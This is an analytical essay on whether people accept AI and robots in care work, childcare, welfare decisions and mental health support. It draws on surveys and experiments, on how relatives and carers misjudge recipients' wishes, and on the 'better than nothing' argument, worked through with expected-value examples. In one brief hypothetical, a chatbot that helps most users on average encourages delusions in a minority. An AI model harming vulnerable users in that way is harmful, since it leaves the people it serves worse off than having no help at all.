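Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to separate objections that better technology would remove from objections that it wouldn't. Their 2,357 American respondents each rated an average of ten of 940 occupations, first assuming today's AI and then assuming an AI that did the job better than humans and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with today's AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

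Respondents also rated how morally repugnant it would be to use AI in each job, on a scale from 1 to 7. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, the scale covers concerns about human dignity and betrayal, and the belief that some things are wrong whatever their benefits. About 12% of occupations stayed off limits however good the AI was. Childcare workers scored 5.86, close to clergy at 5.91 and far above file clerks at 2.17. Each occupation received only about 25 ratings, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of two points, each average would be uncertain by about 0.8 either way. That would be too imprecise to rank childcare workers against clergy, but the gap between childcare workers and file clerks is much larger than this uncertainty.

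This is the best evidence that many people object to AI childcare on principle, but it is much weaker evidence that they object because children are vulnerable. Marriage and family therapists scored 5.64, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52. Most people who see a marriage therapist are competent adults, and athletes don't look after anyone. Childcare, like the clergy, may be on the list because people think the work is about a relationship between humans. Researchers could test whether vulnerability adds to the objection by comparing occupations that differ mainly in whom they serve, such as teachers of six-year-olds and teachers of adults.

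People want human help for themselves too. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 American adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University researchers wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices.

It is also hard to know what respondents imagined when Friis and Riley told them that an AI outperformed a childcare worker. If part of the job is to become fond of the child, a machine that can't do that doesn't outperform a human who does, even if fewer accidents happen in its care. A respondent who reasoned this way would count as objecting on principle, though she might say she was judging performance. Riley cautioned in *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) that people may answer differently once automation is no longer hypothetical.

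### Error, development and consent

People openly say they fear errors. One of the Israeli daughters imagined the robot mixing up Dahlia's medicines and killing her. This fear can justify stricter standards for vulnerable people even if the machine is equally reliable for everyone. Suppose a device announces the wrong dose once in every 1,000 reminders. An alert woman who knows her pills catches nine out of ten mistakes, while a man with dementia catches one in ten. He will take a wrong dose nine times in every 10,000 reminders, compared with once for her. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public reasons this way, but if they do, their objections should weaken as the device gets more accurate or when someone else checks the pills. Friis and Riley's results suggest that better performance wouldn't be enough, at least for childcare.

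Pollsters have found that people worry about AI harming children's development, but they haven't shown that this worry causes people to reject AI teachers. In a Common Sense Media survey reported by Education Week (2026), seven in ten parents and 62% of teenagers worried that AI might make children less creative. Yankouskaya, who said she was shocked by how many people would let AI teach their children, noted that its long-term effects on children's memory and thinking are still unknown. A similar worry could apply to old people, who may lose abilities they stop using. Wangmo and colleagues suggest this may be why household robots were less popular in Switzerland than robots that make calls, since older people often want to do as much as they can themselves.

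People may object because the recipient can't consent, but so far this is only a plausible inference. People may be glad that AI services exist for others partly because they respect other people's choices, but a baby can't choose an AI nanny, and a man with advanced dementia may not understand that he has an AI carer. However, AboJabel and Abo-Rass excluded people caring for relatives with dementia, and the Swiss survey didn't ask about consent. Support for age checks could reflect concern about consent, but it could equally reflect fear of harm.

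Disabled people would provide the clearest test of whether these objections are about consent, but these surveys provide the least information about them. The 2012 Eurobarometer grouped them with children and older people in a single answer option, so its results don't show how many respondents objected on behalf of disabled people. A woman who uses a wheelchair can accept or refuse a robot carer as well as anyone else. If consent is what matters, people should object much less to her robot than to one for a man with dementia who needs the same physical help. If they object equally to both, they are probably reacting to dependence itself, or to the thought of a machine handling someone's body, and may be giving her agreement less weight than they should.

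## What recipients want and how well others guess it

Few of the people who answered these surveys needed care themselves. Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, compared people who need care with people who don't. In June 2020 they recruited 1,273 American adults online and asked them to imagine suddenly needing nursing care and moving into a home where humans and robots shared the work. About half read that a human carer ran their ward, and the rest read that a robot did. Everyone then read two scenes, one in which the carer brings them a glass of water and encourages them to drink it, and one in which the carer helps them with personal hygiene. After each scene, they rated from 0 to 6 how far they agreed that they felt comfortable.

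Participants' comfort averaged 4.39 with human carers and 3.71 with robots. But among the 114 participants who said they already needed nursing care, comfort didn't differ significantly between the human and the robot in either scene.

The regression for the glass of water shows how large the difference between the two groups was:

comfort = 4.85 − 0.89 × robot + 0.01 × needs care + 1.01 × robot × needs care

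Each variable is 1 if it applies to the participant and 0 if it doesn't. For someone who doesn't need care, predicted comfort is 4.85 with the human and 3.96 with the robot, a drop of 0.89. For someone who does, the last term also applies with the robot and adds 1.01, which more than offsets the drop, so predicted comfort is 4.86 with the human and 4.98 with the robot. In the washing scene, the drop is 0.63 and the last term adds 0.68.

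Among people who need care, the robot scored 0.12 points higher than the human, but that lead is too small to show that they prefer robots. Only 57 of them read about a robot and 57 about a human, so the margin of error is about half a point either way. They might actually mind robots, a little under half as much as other people do.

The result for washing is also less secure than the result for the glass of water. Of the 114, 84 were men, although the sample as a whole was mostly women, and women tended to be less comfortable with the robot. When Schönmann and colleagues let the effect of the robot vary with age and gender, the cancelling term for washing fell to 0.46 and was no longer statistically significant. The term for the glass of water fell to 0.75 but stayed significant.

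Other limits apply to both scenes. Participants reported their own need for care by answering a single yes-or-no question. Their median age was 44, while the median American care recipient in 2019 was 72. None of them met a robot, so they had to imagine what it looked like and how well it worked. The date may also have affected their answers, since in June 2020 a human carer could bring Covid-19 into the room.

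Careless answering may also explain the result, because some people in online panels agree with whatever they see. They would say that they need nursing care, that they feel comfortable in every scene and that talking to a robot would be relaxing. Participants who said they needed care had nearly the same predicted comfort, between 4.8 and 5.0, in all four combinations of carer and scene, although washing made everyone else less comfortable. Among those who read about the robot, more comfortable participants tended to agree more with positive statements about robots, but not to reject negative ones more. This doesn't prove carelessness, since being used to care could also make washing seem ordinary. But in a group of 114, a few dozen careless people would be enough to distort the comparison.

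*Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels* supports this finding. It reports whether older people preferred a human or a robot to help with various tasks. Those who could manage alone preferred a human for every kind of personal care. Those who were partly or wholly dependent had a weaker preference for humans, or even preferred robots, for shaving, bathing, dressing, walking and brushing their teeth. The groups differed significantly on six of the seven personal tasks, and dependence accounted for between 7% and 52% of the variation in preferences. The respondents were old and many of the tasks were intimate, so the study provides evidence where Schönmann and colleagues' study is weakest.

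Schönmann and colleagues suggest that people who receive care compare the robot with the human carers they know, while everyone else compares it with an ideal human carer. A recipient might think, for example, of a carer who is running late and has six more people to wash. Recipients may also be more used to assistive devices and see more use for them.

### Disabled people in their own words

Disabled people may prefer a robot because having a carer around is tiring, a reason that someone who has never had a carer might not think of. In *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities*, one participant with personal assistants described feeling "like being at 'work'" because of the need to stay cheerful and do nice things for them. The participant knew this wasn't part of the arrangement and was trying to learn to relax with other people in the house,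 but thought it would be easier with a robot. Seven participants, a majority, expected a robot to give them more freedom because they could do things when they wanted, without waiting for an assistant, a nurse or a relative. Two saw having fewer people around as an advantage in itself. Another two said having a robot when no human was there would make them feel safer, rather than more independent.

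*WeHelp* (2024), a paper on a robot that its user can also control directly, reports a different reason from a 70-year-old woman who began using a wheelchair after a stroke. She found it "kind of embarrassing" to go to the bathroom with a carer she didn't know, and thought a robot would embarrass her less. She was only one person, and she may have been polite because she was talking to people who were building her a robot.

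Some people also feel obliged to robots. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) describes a care-home resident who didn't want to "burden" the robot too much.

These accounts show that a competent adult can prefer a machine for reasons other than being unable to get a human carer. A proxy who thinks human company is the best part of care could easily miss this. The accounts can't show how many disabled people would want a robot.

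### Where greater need goes with less acceptance

Sick people view AI in medicine much less favourably than healthy people do. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries, conducted between February and November 2023. Of those who described their health as very poor, 26.6% had an extremely negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 1.3% of those in very good health. Only 26.0% of patients in very poor health said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 50.4% of those in very good health.

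These percentages probably exaggerate the effect of illness. Only about 200 patients were in very poor health, and 57 of them came from African hospitals, which supplied 5% of the whole sample and whose patients were unusually likely to have extremely negative views of AI. But after Busch and colleagues allowed for differences between hospitals, the odds of a more favourable view of AI were still only 0.15 times as high for patients in very poor health as for those in very good health. The question about general views didn't mention replacing doctors, so some patients may have been thinking of software that reads X-rays for a radiologist.

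People who claim welfare benefits are also warier of AI than people who don't. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. They asked claimants and non-claimants for their own answers and for guesses at the other group's, so the results show how accurately each group guessed. The studies were about deciding benefit claims, so they don't show whether people would want a robot carer.

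The first study surveyed 987 Americans, a fifth of whom were claimants. Participants read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In every combination, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by 5.9 points on average. In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain answered questions about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and the average difference was 5.7 points.

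A difference of this size almost vanishes from an ordinary opinion poll. Suppose non-claimants average 40 on the scale and claimants 34.1. If claimants are 20% of the sample, the overall average is

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 34.1 = 38.8

so the claimants' reluctance moves the result by only 1.2 points. The same thing happens in the opposite direction in Schönmann and colleagues' experiment. People who needed care made up 9% of that sample. For the glass of water, the robot's penalty was 0.79 in the whole sample and 0.89 among people who didn't need care, although it was absent among those who did. A government that polled the public would therefore underestimate how much claimants dislike AI decisions and overestimate how much people in care dislike robots, even if every answer was honest and the sample was perfectly representative.

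The third study, by Dong and colleagues, is harder to interpret. Its 800 American participants chose between two AI programmes in each of 30 pairs, with no human option. Halving a programme's waiting time raised the chance that someone would choose it by 11 percentage points for claimants and 19 for non-claimants. A 50% higher chance of wrongful rejection lowered it by 58 points for claimants and 64 for non-claimants. Overall, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy about 9% less. So claimants don't seem to simply care more about mistakes. Dong and colleagues suggest that something else, which the study didn't measure, matters to them.

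### Why need might work in both directions

Needing a service seems to make people more open to a robot carer but less open to an AI that decides their benefits. None of the studies tested why, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

One is that people feel shame in front of human carers but not in front of a machine. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, a philosophical paper on robots in the care of older people, argues for letting robots help with using the toilet, showering and dressing. It argues that accepting a robot's help is more like using a tool than being handled by a stranger, so it may damage a person's dignity less. A benefit claim involves no such exposure, so a machine would not have this advantage there. Results from Schönmann and colleagues offer some support for the argument. The researchers had expected people to object to the robot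 more strongly for washing than for the glass of water, but the gap between human and robot was smaller for washing (0.56 points) than for the water (0.78).

But shame doesn't explain well why people who need care differ from people who don't. If it did, needing care should increase acceptance of the robot most in the washing scene, but the cancelling term was larger for the glass of water. People who needed care were also almost a point more comfortable than others with a human washing them, which suggests that embarrassment fades with experience. And earlier research described in *Investigating Elderly Individuals' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Companion Robots* found older people open to robots for reminders, housework and conversation but reluctant to have one help with bathing or the toilet.

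Another possible explanation is the harm that errors cause. A robot that fails to bring a glass of water is a nuisance, while a programme that wrongly rejects a claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Dong and colleagues told participants about wrongful rejections in nearly every scenario, whereas Schönmann and colleagues' scenes contained no mistakes. Errors must explain part of the difference, since accuracy strongly affected everyone's answers, but they can't explain all of it. British claimants were less willing than non-claimants even when the AI made no more errors than public servants, and in the third study claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did.

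Past treatment by institutions could also make people wary. The Max Planck Institute's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes Smart Check, a programme Amsterdam tested for selecting welfare applications to investigate. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion, and the city suspended it. Welfare claimants have more reason than most people to remember such cases. Busch and colleagues similarly suggest that very ill patients may be wary because they have had more chances to experience a misdiagnosis or prolonged treatment. They also note that chronic illness often brings depression, which could make people more pessimistic about any new technology.

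The problem with this explanation is that the alternative to the AI was a public servant from the same institution, and a claimant who distrusts the benefits office should distrust its staff too. The explanation works only if claimants think a machine would treat them worse than the staff do, perhaps because they couldn't reason with it. But telling British participants that a rejected claimant could appeal to a human made no significant difference to their preferences.

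What the AI is doing may matter more. The robot with the glass of water helps the person in the bed, while the benefits programme judges the person who applies. Respondents in the European survey of robot functions also disliked machines with authority over patients, and the question that drew such distrust from Busch and colleagues' sickest patients was about a vital decision. To test this, researchers could ask people who need care about two systems, one that brings them things and one that decides how many hours of care they get. If the task matters more, they should be relatively open to the first and wary of the second.

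### How well others guess

In Dong and colleagues' American study, non-claimants who answered as if they were claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by 6.4 points. Non-claimants were themselves 5.9 points more willing than claimants, so their guesses were half a point above their own group's answers. They seem to have imagined making a claim and then given much the same answers as before. British non-claimants did slightly better, overestimating by 4.2 points when the real gap was 5.7, so they had moved about a quarter of the way from their own view to the claimants'.

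The British participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. Each of 20 guesses that fell within five points of the other group's average earned three pence, for up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee. A larger bonus might have made them think harder, but it probably wouldn't have given them facts about claimants that they lacked. Non-claimants who had once claimed other benefits, or who knew someone on Universal Credit, weren't detectably better at guessing.

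Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. They link this to the theory that people with less power have more reason to learn how the majority thinks. The British study supports their conclusion, since claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, within the margin of error. The American evidence is weaker. Claimants in the first study underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points, not much less than non-claimants' error about claimants, and fewer than a hundred claimants made guesses.

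In the third study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' interest in speed by 8.2 percentage points and in accuracy by 4.9. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy by 8.0 points. Non-claimants misjudged claimants in all three studies, but it is less certain that claimants judge non-claimants accurately.

Families make similar mistakes about technology in the home. In *DO OLDER ADULTS AND THEIR CHILDREN AGREE*, Berridge (2019) interviewed 18 women who received home-delivered meals from Meals on Wheels and 10 of their adult children. The children liked location tracking, sensors and webcams more than their mothers did. They also underestimated how well their mothers could understand these devices and how important it was to involve them fully in the decision. The sample is tiny, but underestimating a mother's understanding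 is worrying because a son who thinks she won't understand a webcam has little reason to ask her about it, and so won't find out that she objects.

*Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* attributes such disagreements to the risks and benefits of monitoring falling on different people. The child is reassured, while the parent loses privacy. Even someone who sincerely intends to respect a parent's wishes can be wrong about what they are. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of people without siblings who look after parents from a distance, many said that a parent's wishes should come before everything else, including health. But one thought that protecting privacy was unnecessary "if it is just between relatives".

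Professional carers seem to err the other way, at least about company. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* (Tobis, 2023), 48 older people who attended day care in Poland and 53 carers, some of them still students, spent an hour or more with a real robot. The older people agreed more strongly than the carers that a robot should accompany its owner in everyday activities (an average of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6) and that it could make an older person less lonely (4.4, compared with 4.0). But they also wanted more control, agreeing more strongly that the older person should be in charge of the robot and should be able to turn it off when friends visited.

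Older people gave higher ratings to most of the statements, including one that it was acceptable for the robot to tell relatives or carers about their health problems, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to agree. The groups also differed in age, education and health. But it makes sense to want both more company from the robot and more control over it, and a carer who sees robots mainly as a threat to human contact might not expect that.

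Carers' own work affects what they like about robots. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues surveyed 298 carers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking. The carers were generally positive, particularly about deliveries and heavy work, and they mentioned a lighter workload as a benefit. A patient might care more about how it feels to be lifted by a robot.

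In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, care home staff and residents agreed that a resident's own decision should come before the robot's efforts to get them to therapy. But staff wanted exceptions for walking back alone, because they might not be able to find the resident afterwards. They may be right about some residents, since a carer may know about a danger that the resident has forgotten. Proxies make an error when they are wrong about what recipients want, but not necessarily when they want something different for them.

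It is harder to find out who is right when the recipient has dementia. *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a review of research on assistive robots, reports that 73% of carers described positive interactions with a robot, compared with 43% of the people with dementia. A daughter who enjoys the robot may overestimate how much her father does. Even so, researchers often have to rely on carers' judgement. In *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, for example, carers predicted which of five types of robot people with dementia would accept. Their predictions would be more useful if someone compared them with how people with dementia responded to the robots.

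Proxies make these mistakes in both directions, so assuming that recipients always want more AI than their proxies think, or always less, won't correct for them. The Israeli caregivers who told AboJabel and Abo-Rass that they strongly opposed a robot for their parents were more opposed than most of the dependent older people in these studies, so they may have misjudged what their parents wanted. But AboJabel and Abo-Rass interviewed only the children, and the parents might have shared their children's view.

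### "But obviously not for me"

Asking recipients is better than asking their proxies, but many older people don't think of themselves as the recipients. *'But obviously not for me'* (Neven, 2010) studied older people who tested a prototype health robot. The designers imagined a user who would need and want the robot. The testers thought it was for somebody lonely who needed care and company, and presented themselves as healthy, independent people who were helping with research. This let them enjoy the robot without admitting to being old. Their views didn't change how the designers pictured older users.

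Frennert (2014), in *Older People and the Adoption of Innovations*, found the same thing in Sweden. Older people considered robots "good for others but not themselves", and their relatives thought a robot was "not for my relative but for other older people". This looks like the support-adoption gap among American adults, but need and tolerance don't fully explain it. Frennert found that older people tended to look down on other old people, so accepting the robot would have meant joining a group they thought less of.

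People also refuse robots for reasons other than stigma. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* describes a French study of 11 older people who found a robot easy to use and amusing but not useful. They felt uneasy and stigmatised, and trying the robot didn't change their minds. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* reports interviews in Switzerland with people whose average age was 87. Many said they were "too old" to learn how to use the humanoid robot, which is almost the opposite of the reason Neven's testers gave. Offering to teach them patiently might change that answer, but it wouldn't help someone who feels insulted by being offered a robot.

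The wording of survey questions can hide what recipients want for themselves. Many of the statements in Tobis's questionnaire were about what a robot should do for "the older person". A 75-year-old woman at a day-care centre could agree that a robot should keep the older person company while thinking of someone else there, not herself.

Schönmann and colleagues' comparison has a related problem, because it relies on people to say that they need nursing care. Neven's testers would probably have said they didn't, whatever help they were getting. The 114 people who said they did may have been unusually willing to admit that they needed help, and such people may also find it easier to accept help from a robot.

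## The argument that AI is better than nothing

Some people use AI because they can't get anything else. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 American adults, conducted with the pollster Gallup in late 2025. A quarter of them had used AI for health information or advice. Among those who had done so in the past 30 days, 16% said one reason was that they couldn't get access to a doctor or other provider, and 14% said they couldn't pay for a visit. The share who said they couldn't pay was 32% among those earning less than $24,000 a year and 2% among those earning $180,000 or more. The most common reasons were more ordinary, such as wanting an answer quickly (71%).

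People who can't afford a therapist may use AI a lot without thinking especially well of it. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 395 users of Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support. Two of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Users wrote about why they had never had therapy or what their therapy had been like. Those who mentioned cost had 70% more sessions with Ash than otherwise similar users, but they didn't rate it as significantly more helpful. Those who mentioned shame or stigma rated it 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale, but they didn't use it more. Those who mentioned trouble getting an appointment used Ash more and rated it somewhat higher. All 395 were existing users who had chosen to write, so people who disliked Ash were probably underrepresented.

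*Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* (Franze, Lushington and Loetscher, 2026) asked 82 Australians who had used both AI and a professional what they would choose "in an ideal world". Forty-three wanted both, 22 wanted only a professional, 16 wanted only AI and one wanted neither. Counting those who wanted both, 79% wanted a professional and 72% wanted AI. They strongly preferred AI for cost and ease of access, and professionals for trustworthiness and emotional support. If professionals became free and plentiful, many of these people would presumably keep using AI, but few would rely on it alone.

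But a lack of human help doesn't explain all use of AI. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 for *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, and 35% said they used AI for their mental health in a typical week. People with low incomes were no more likely to do so than people with high incomes, and people with no close friends were no more likely than those with some. People who had seen a professional had about twice the odds of using AI of those who never had. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) similarly found that people often turned to AI companions when other help was out of reach or hard to enlist, but that users weren't always isolated.

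### What a choice under scarcity shows

If someone uses a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist, her choice shows only that she prefers it to her other options. The same is true of the hospital patients who preferred a virtual nurse to a harried provider.

Jagemann, Stegemann and colleagues (2024), in *Gender differences in preferences for mental health apps in the general population*, provide figures that show how price can hide a preference. In 2023 they asked 2,108 Germans to choose repeatedly between imaginary treatments that differed in provider, content, cost and waiting time. From these choices they estimated how many points each feature added to a treatment's appeal or took away from it. Adding up the women's average points for provider and cost, with content and waiting time held equal, gives these totals:

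| Treatment | Provider | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist, insurance pays | 60.8 | 99.6 | 160.4 |
| Therapist, €35 a month | 60.8 | 7.6 | 68.4 |
| AI, insurance pays | −60.8 | 99.6 | 38.8 |
| Therapist, €120 a month | 60.8 | −107.0 | −46.2 |

The average woman and the average man would both choose free AI over a therapist at €120 a month, but would choose the therapist at €35. Only about 8% of the German sample preferred AI, but someone who saw them choose only between free AI and the expensive therapist might conclude that Germans in general preferred it.

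People don't always prefer a human to an AI when both are free and available. In three experiments in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between written replies from a human and from an AI, and they picked the human 57% to 62% of the time. But in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), between 63% and 76% of participants chose a chatbot over a human stranger for a conversation about a recent emotional experience. Shi and colleagues suggest that people expect more judgement in a conversation than in a single reply. So not everyone who confides in an AI does so because no human is available.

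In two of their experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the stranger, regardless of which they had chosen. After exclusions, 944 participants had each talked about their experience by text for five minutes. The AI conversations received clearly better ratings than the human ones only from people who had wanted the AI. People who had wanted a human and got the AI didn't find it more empathetic than other participants found the strangers, though they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model gave the AI's messages equal empathy scores in both groups. People therefore seem to value the same service less when they wanted something else. A trial whose volunteers are keen to try a chatbot may overestimate how much it would help patients who get one because the clinic has no therapist.

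The experiments also showed that using AI changes what people want. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human. They may have found the AI better than they expected, since they rated its support more highly afterwards. Even so, a clinic can't justify replacing its therapists with AI by surveying patients who have already used the AI for a year, because using it would have partly shaped their answers.

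### Experiments on waiting

To find out what people would accept when humans are scarce, researchers could vary how long participants must wait for a human, or tell them that no human is coming. Few have varied the wait, and none of the researchers below set out to tell participants that no human was coming.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises research by Rubin and colleagues in which participants could have an immediate reply from an AI or wait for one from a human. Many chose to wait, some of them just for a human to read what they had written without replying. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years, although it is doubtful that so many would really wait that long. The other 60% preferred the AI's immediate reply. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also concludes that people tend to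 prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

Waiting time barely mattered in the German study, where it accounted for 4% of the average decision, compared with 55% for cost and 31% for the provider. But Jagemann and colleagues offered feedback within either an hour or three days. They note that German patients wait an average of 142 days between a first consultation and the start of therapy, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who face waits that long.

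Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, tested waits closer to real ones. They asked 802 Australians to choose between screening programmes that returned results in two days, a week or the current two weeks. Each extra day of waiting lowered a programme's appeal by 0.030 points. Having AI read the scans alone, instead of two specialists who could see the AI's results, lowered it by 1.153. Results would therefore have to arrive about 38 days sooner to make up for the loss of the specialists, which is impossible when the current wait is 14 days. These figures are averages across a divided sample. About 40% cared mainly about accuracy and had no significant objection to AI working alone, while 42% were strongly against it.

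In these experiments, a human was nearly always available to those who waited or paid. Someone who would wait two weeks for a radiologist might accept AI immediately if the nearest radiologist were in another country. *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, a Chinese experiment during the Covid-19 pandemic, also varied the wait. *AI as Doctors* (Chan and Cutler, 2026), a planned study of 2,400 people, will vary the wait, the price, medical liability and whether the doctor is the patient's own. Chan and Cutler registered the study in February 2026, with an end date of January 2027.

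### The argument step by step

The better-than-nothing argument is the claim that AI is justified for people who would otherwise get no service, even if it falls short of a human. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. These people need a service, and no human will provide it in the time that matters.
2. They would be better off with the AI than with no service.
3. Giving them the AI makes nobody else worse off and doesn't reduce their own chance of getting a human.
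4. It is right to give people something that benefits them and harms nobody, even if it isn't the best they could have.

A trial that compares AI with no treatment tests only the second premise, that AI is better than nothing. Even if the AI does better, a health minister can't conclude from the trial that patients would otherwise get no treatment, because the trial's designers created that condition themselves.

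The first premise is often weaker than it sounds, because people who can't get a professional may still be able to get help from someone else. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting every day with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had first met briefly face to face, which may have helped, and it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. But a scheme that pairs lonely people with each other needs no therapists and costs little. A council that compares a companion robot only with nothing leaves out this alternative, which makes the robot look better.

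Whether the first premise is true may also depend on who is making the argument. A charity with no influence over hospital budgets is reporting a fact when it says that a village has no nurse, but a health ministry that says so is describing its own decision.

AI could benefit its users on average and still harm some of them. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and 90 of them each gain 5 points of wellbeing while the other 10 each lose 15. The average gain is (90 × 5 − 10 × 15) ÷ 100 = 3 points, so the chatbot is better than nothing on average. But the ten might be people whose delusions it encourages, and for them it is much worse than nothing. If the provider can identify them in advance, it has no good reason to include them. If it can't, anyone making the argument has to justify risking serious harm to some people for a moderate benefit to others, which is harder than justifying help that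 harms no one.

The comparison with nothing also sets almost no minimum for quality. A chatbot worth 1 point and one worth 8 are both better than nothing, so the argument gives a developer no reason to provide the better one, even at the same price.

### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

The third premise rules out displacement, which here includes losing the chance of a human. An invented example shows how much of it would cancel the benefit. Let no service be worth 0 to a patient, AI 3 and a human 10. Without AI, she has a 40% chance of getting a human, so her expected value is

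0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

Now suppose that she gets the AI whenever she doesn't get a human. If her chance of a human is *q*, her expected value is

10*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 7*q*

If the AI has no effect on her chance of getting a human, *q* is still 0.4 and the value rises to 5.8. But that chance might fall, perhaps because the clinic no longer feels pressure to hire. The value is above 4 only while *q* is greater than 1/7, or about 14%, so the AI can reduce her chance of getting a human by up to about 26 percentage points before it leaves her worse off on average.

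The result depends heavily on how good her chances were to begin with:

| Chance of a human without AI | Expected value without AI | Chance of a human needed once AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | any, even 0% |
| 40% | 4 | more than 14% |
| 70% | 7 | more than 57% |
| 90% | 9 | more than 86% |

For someone with a 20% chance of getting a human, the AI alone is worth more than that chance. For someone with a 90% chance, losing five percentage points is enough to cancel the gain from having the AI. The argument is therefore strongest for the people least likely to get a human, and a policy that is good for them could be bad for others who get the same service. The result also depends on how good the AI is. In the 40% case, an AI worth more than 4 would be an improvement even if it replaced every human.

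Some patients can lose even when the average rises. Suppose that seeing a human is worth 10 points to a patient, the AI is worth 3, and no care is worth 0. A clinic has 100 patients, each with a 40% chance of seeing a human, so 40 of them do, for a total of 400 points. The clinic then brings in the AI and halves its human staff. Now 20 patients see a human and 80 get the AI, for a total of 440, but 20 patients have dropped from 10 points to 3. The clinic could defend this as a better use of its money, but it could no longer say that everyone who got the AI would otherwise have had nothing.

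It is unclear how much AI displaces human care. Of the 511 AI users in the survey by Ueda and colleagues who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28.4% said they had seen one less often since they started using AI, and 14.3% said more often. The first figure could include people who finished treatment before they tried a chatbot, so it isn't the share whom AI drew away from therapy. Among people still in treatment, only 15.7% said they went less often, while 25.6% said they went more often. West Health asked a more direct question, and 14% of recent users said that what the AI told them had led them to skip seeing a provider they would otherwise have seen, though some of those visits may have been unnecessary.

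People could also drift away from human help gradually. In a 28-day study of 981 people, Shi and colleagues found that daily conversations with AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. One possible reason, according to *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), is that users get used to instant attention and come to expect it from human carers, who can't provide it. These are all changes in what users choose. The surveys don't measure whether funders cut human services because an AI service exists.

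### Can a benefit be wrong?

The fourth premise seems hard to deny, and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained why in *Exploitation* (1996), where he discussed what he called the non-worseness claim. Roughly, it holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving them alone if the deal benefits them, they consent to it and it harms nobody else. Imagine a company that sells a mediocre AI therapist at a high profit in a town without therapists. Critics call the company exploitative but have no complaint about companies that have never done anything for the town. If the residents want the product and are better off with it, it is odd to condemn only the company that helped them.

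The claim seriously challenges anyone who objects to AI care on principle, but its conditions exclude many of the disputed cases. Small children and many people with advanced dementia can't give the required consent. Displacement breaks the condition that nobody else is harmed. It also matters whether the provider was free to do nothing. A private company may owe the town nothing, but a public health service has a duty to treat its patients, so showing that a poor chatbot is no worse than ignoring them wouldn't clear it of blame.

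Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) adds an option that Wertheimer's comparison leaves out. In its example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both, but either way the rubble will crush your arms. Most people would accept that you may do nothing, because losing your arms is a terrible sacrifice. They would also accept that it would be wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other without further injury. Together, these judgements seem to imply that if you aren't going to save both children, you should save neither. That can't be right, since it would leave a child dead so that you could avoid doing something wrong.

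Horton's solution is that you may do nothing only if you are unwilling to make the sacrifice. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, the sacrifice no longer excuses you from saving the other, and you ought to save both. He applies this to charity, arguing that people may be free not to give, but that those willing to give a certain amount should give it where it does much more good.

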